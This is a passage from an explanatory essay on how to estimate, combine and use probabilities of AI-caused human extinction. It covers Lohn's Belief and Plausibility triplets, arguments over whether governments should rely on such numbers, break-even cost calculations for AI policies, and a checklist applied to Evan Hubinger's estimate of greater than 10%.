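The correction moves an estimate towards whatever the risk would be if the argument failed, so it lowers very high estimates. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning above 999,999,999 in a billion. Anyone relying on that model should be much less confident that the incumbent will win, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in a billion.

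The highest estimate of AI risk that Scribner lists is Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, which leaves humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance. Suppose the argument for it has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20% in that case. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 99.99% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 92%

This is still extremely high, but humanity's chance of avoiding doom has risen from 0.01% to 8%.

Ord and colleagues say that moderate estimates hardly need correcting, and that a correction might change 10% to 10.001%. That is true when the argument behind the estimate is almost certainly sound, but nobody can say that of an argument about superintelligence. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument behind Carlsmith's 5% estimate is seriously flawed, their overall estimate depends heavily on how likely they think extinction would be if it is. Putting that risk at 20% gives an overall estimate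 of 12.5%, while putting it at 0.1% gives about 2.6%.

Independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce this uncertainty. A 2008 safety analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons why any black holes the collider made would be harmless. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate. Any that didn't evaporate should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside Earth or other bodies without destroying them. And if they lost their charge, any that could swallow Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 1,000. Estimates of AI risk from surveys, tournaments and chains of steps are much less independent.

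### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much of a forecaster's uncertainty comes from ignorance. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting ignorance separately. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One of those has a star, two are blank, and the three unseen sides could be anything.

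Suppose we have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one of them has a star. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But we know of only one star among the six sides, so our evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, because only two definitely have none. Lohn calls this 4/6 Plausibility, the share that the evidence against a star doesn't rule out.

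Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1:

[C, N, I] = [certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, ignorance]

Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. For the die, where a star stands for a catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, Lohn ignores the unknown part, I, and calculates C/(C + N), so very different triplets can give the same probability.

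| C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert is like someone who has seen every side of a four-sided die and knows that one side has a star. The second knows almost nothing, but the little evidence available favours safety by three to one. Research could completely change the second expert's mind but not the first's, because the first has nothing left to learn.

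Lohn applies this to the two camps in the adversarial collaboration, whose median estimates Rosenberg and colleagues put at 25% and 0.1% when the project began. Both camps could have had a Belief of 0.05%, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the concerned camp and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the sceptical one. They would then have agreed about the evidence for catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. Lohn doubts this, because the concerned camp took the fate of less intelligent species as evidence of danger. To find out, organisers would also need to ask how strong the evidence is that catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

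The answers would help explain disagreements, but they wouldn't determine a probability. If the second expert in the table found a little more evidence of danger and raised C from 0.001 to 0.002, the probability would rise from 25% to 40%, although the expert would still be 99.5% ignorant. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety would give about 50% before and after the change. Lohn also suggests that some experts who say 25% may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], which his formula would turn into a probability of 100%.

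Combining experts' estimates requires choosing how to treat the belief they don't assign to catastrophe, and how to handle contradictions between them. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both treat the rest as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If both instead assign the rest to safety, multiplying their figures gives 3% for agreement on catastrophe, 68% for agreement on safety and 29% for contradiction. Dempster's rule, one standard method, discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 3/71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule, another standard method, counts the contradiction as ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

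Lohn calls this variety of rules an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, he recommends a method closer to averaging.

A decision-maker would still not know what to do. Suppose a ticket costs $3 and pays $6 if the die shows a star. The ticket is worth $1 if none of the unseen sides has a star and $4 if all of them do. Belief and Plausibility give that range, but to decide whether to buy, the buyer has to assume something about the unseen sides or adopt a rule such as always preparing for the worst. For the second expert in the table, the range runs from 0.1% to 99.7%, which could justify almost any policy. Lohn accepts that experts' triplets may be no more accurate than their probabilities, and says that his main aim is to help people understand and communicate risk.

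### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk. In their view, a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricted the open release of AI models, for example, would have to justify this to the people and companies who benefit from open models, and a forecaster's number is not a justification. They add that people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure was about a thousand times lower.

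Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He explains in Scientific American that his team doubted such forecasts were useful for policy, and instead worked out in detail how AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. The team couldn't rule out extinction, but found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome major obstacles. Governments can strengthen these obstacles without first agreeing on a probability.

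In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that the effects of policies are as uncertain as the risk. Allowing only a few developers to build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and give many products the same weaknesses, because they would rely on the same models. They prefer measures that would help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reporting and more research on risks.

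They also recommend, more cautiously, some measures, such as releasing models openly, that would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligence harder to control. This advice makes sense only if an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, so it depends on a probability that they don't state. A reader of their earlier essay similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view of AI more directly, including the claim that people could control advanced systems well enough without aligning them.

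People who defend using probabilities say governments can't avoid deciding whether to accept the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against launching it had no large trials to calculate the danger from, but NASA still had to decide. Similarly, a government that lets AI development continue is acting as if the benefits justify the risk, whether or not it gives the risk a number.

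Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that numbers also make forecasters accountable. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus but was giving a personal view, notes that people interpret words such as "negligible" very differently. She recalls that the site's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some newspapers were still publishing articles saying Russia would not invade. It invaded on 24 February. Unlike that forecast, an extinction forecast for 2100 won't be settled within months.

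Stating probabilities can still expose mistakes much sooner, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines someone who puts the extinction risk from AI at 1 in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts off the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to 1 in 1,000. These figures can't all be right, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. If the person had said only that the risk was negligible, nobody could have found the inconsistency.

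*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. The 1% is the chance of developing the technology, so the chance of extinction would be lower. The conclusion may still be right for research, which is cheap compared with what is at stake, but whether a long pause is justified depends on how large its downsides would be.

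### When 0.4% and 10% lead to the same choice

Ord and colleagues show how to judge the Large Hadron Collider without knowing the exact risk, by starting from the number of expected deaths society would accept. If that number were at most 1,000, the chance of the experiment killing the world's 6.5 billion people would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Anyone who thought the risk was clearly above or below that limit could decide without a better estimate.

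A similar calculation works for policies on AI. Let L be the loss from extinction, C the cost of a policy and r the share of the risk that the policy removes. If the risk without the policy is p, the policy is worth its cost when p × r × L is greater than C. The break-even risk is therefore

p = C / (r × L)

Suppose a government would pay $1 million to prevent one death, and each policy would remove a tenth of the risk. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people, so L is $8,300 trillion. Removing a tenth of the risk is then worth $3.3 trillion if the risk is 0.4%, roughly the XPT superforecasters' median for 2100, and $83 trillion if it is 10%. The costs in the table are also invented.

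| Policy | Cost | Break-even risk | If the risk is 0.4% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and monitoring | $0.1 trillion | 0.012% | worth it | worth it |
| Long slowdown in AI development | $20 trillion | 2.4% | not worth it | worth it |
| Ban on most advanced computing | $200 trillion | 24% | not worth it | not worth it |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 25, but they lead to different choices only for policies that cost between $3.3 trillion and $83 trillion. The slowdown is one of those policies, but the government can decide on it without knowing which estimate is right. If it thinks one of the two is correct, the slowdown is worth its cost as long as the 10% estimate has at least a 21% chance of being that one.

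People who agree about the risk may still disagree about r, the share of it that the slowdown would remove. If the slowdown removed only a hundredth of the risk, its break-even point would rise to 24%, and it would not be worth the cost whether the risk was 0.4% or 10%. If it increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI, then a higher estimate of the danger would be a stronger reason to reject it. The cost is uncertain too. If the slowdown delayed medical advances that would have saved five million lives, its cost would rise by $5 trillion, which would raise the break-even point to 3%.

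The loss L depends on people's values, and someone who also counts future generations might set it a thousand times higher. All three policies would then be worth their cost even at 0.4%. With a large enough loss, any risk, however small, would justify any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

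*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection for someone who accepts 10%, but not for someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million. Ord and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can suggest how it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel out. AI is different because people have described ways it could kill everyone. But a policy meant to reduce the risk could also increase it, and a larger L makes that possibility matter more as well.

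### Judging a published figure

Readers can ask the eight questions below about any estimate. The right-hand column has the answers for the estimate of "greater than 10%" that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September 2026.

| Question | Hubinger's figure |
|---|---|
| Outcome: what counts as the event? | AI kills all humans |
| Horizon: by when must it happen? | within ten years, so by September 2036 |
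| Condition: what does the forecast assume people will do? | not stated |
| Sample: who answered, and who didn't? | one person, replying to a former colleague's post |
| Method: how did they reach the number? | personal judgement, with no calculation given |
| Combination rule: is it a mean, a median or something else? | none, because it is one person's estimate |
| Record: how accurate have their earlier forecasts been? | none given with the estimate |
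| Range: how uncertain are they, and how far do others disagree? | no upper limit given; others range from near 0% to near 100% |

News reports can get even the basic details of an estimate wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's ten-year deadline in the article, but the summary at the top gives the deadline for AI wiping out humanity as "this decade". If that means by the end of 2030, the summary shortens the period to about four years.

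Hubinger's other remarks help identify the missing condition. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he was giving his own view, not Anthropic's, and said that the risk from current models is low. He added that researchers don't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one. His estimate therefore depends on someone building much more capable systems within the decade, and presumably on nobody solving the alignment problem first. Readers who think either condition is less likely than he does have a reason to estimate a lower risk.

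As head of alignment science at a leading AI company, Hubinger probably knows more than most forecasters about unreleased systems and the problems of controlling them. But he volunteered his figure, and other groups' estimates give some idea of how unusual it is. In the XPT, the middle half of superforecasters' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from about zero to 1%, and the middle half of AI experts' from 0.25% to 12%. About a quarter of those experts gave 12% or more, though their deadline was much later than his.

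Hubinger's figure is good evidence that a well-informed insider takes the danger seriously, but weak evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 1% or 40%. Under the assumptions in the previous table, even a 1% risk would easily justify the research and monitoring, but not the slowdown. A government considering the slowdown would therefore need stronger evidence than Hubinger's estimate.
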